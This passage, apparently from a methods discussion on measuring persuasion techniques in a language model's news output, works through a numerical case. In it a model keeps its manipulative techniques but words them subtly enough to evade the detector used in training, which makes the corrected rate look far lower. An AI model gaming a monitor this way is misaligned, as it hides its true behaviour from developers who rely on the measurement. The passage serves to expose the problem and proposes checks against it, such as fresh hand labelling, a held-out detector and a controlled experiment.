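The model could also learn to avoid the detector without giving up the techniques. Suppose its true rate in news stays at 25.3%, but it words the techniques so subtly that the detector's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40, while specificity rises to 0.98. The flagged rate drops from 24% to 11.6%. If the developer corrects this figure with the old error rates, the result is 8.8%, so the true rate appears to have fallen by almost two thirds.

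To catch this, the developer would need to label a new random sample by hand after each round of training. A second detector not used in training would also help, though both detectors may miss the same subtle wording. To find out whether the model had become less persuasive, the developer would have to compare the old and new versions in an experiment. This would take about 2,450 people per group if a 2-point difference matters.
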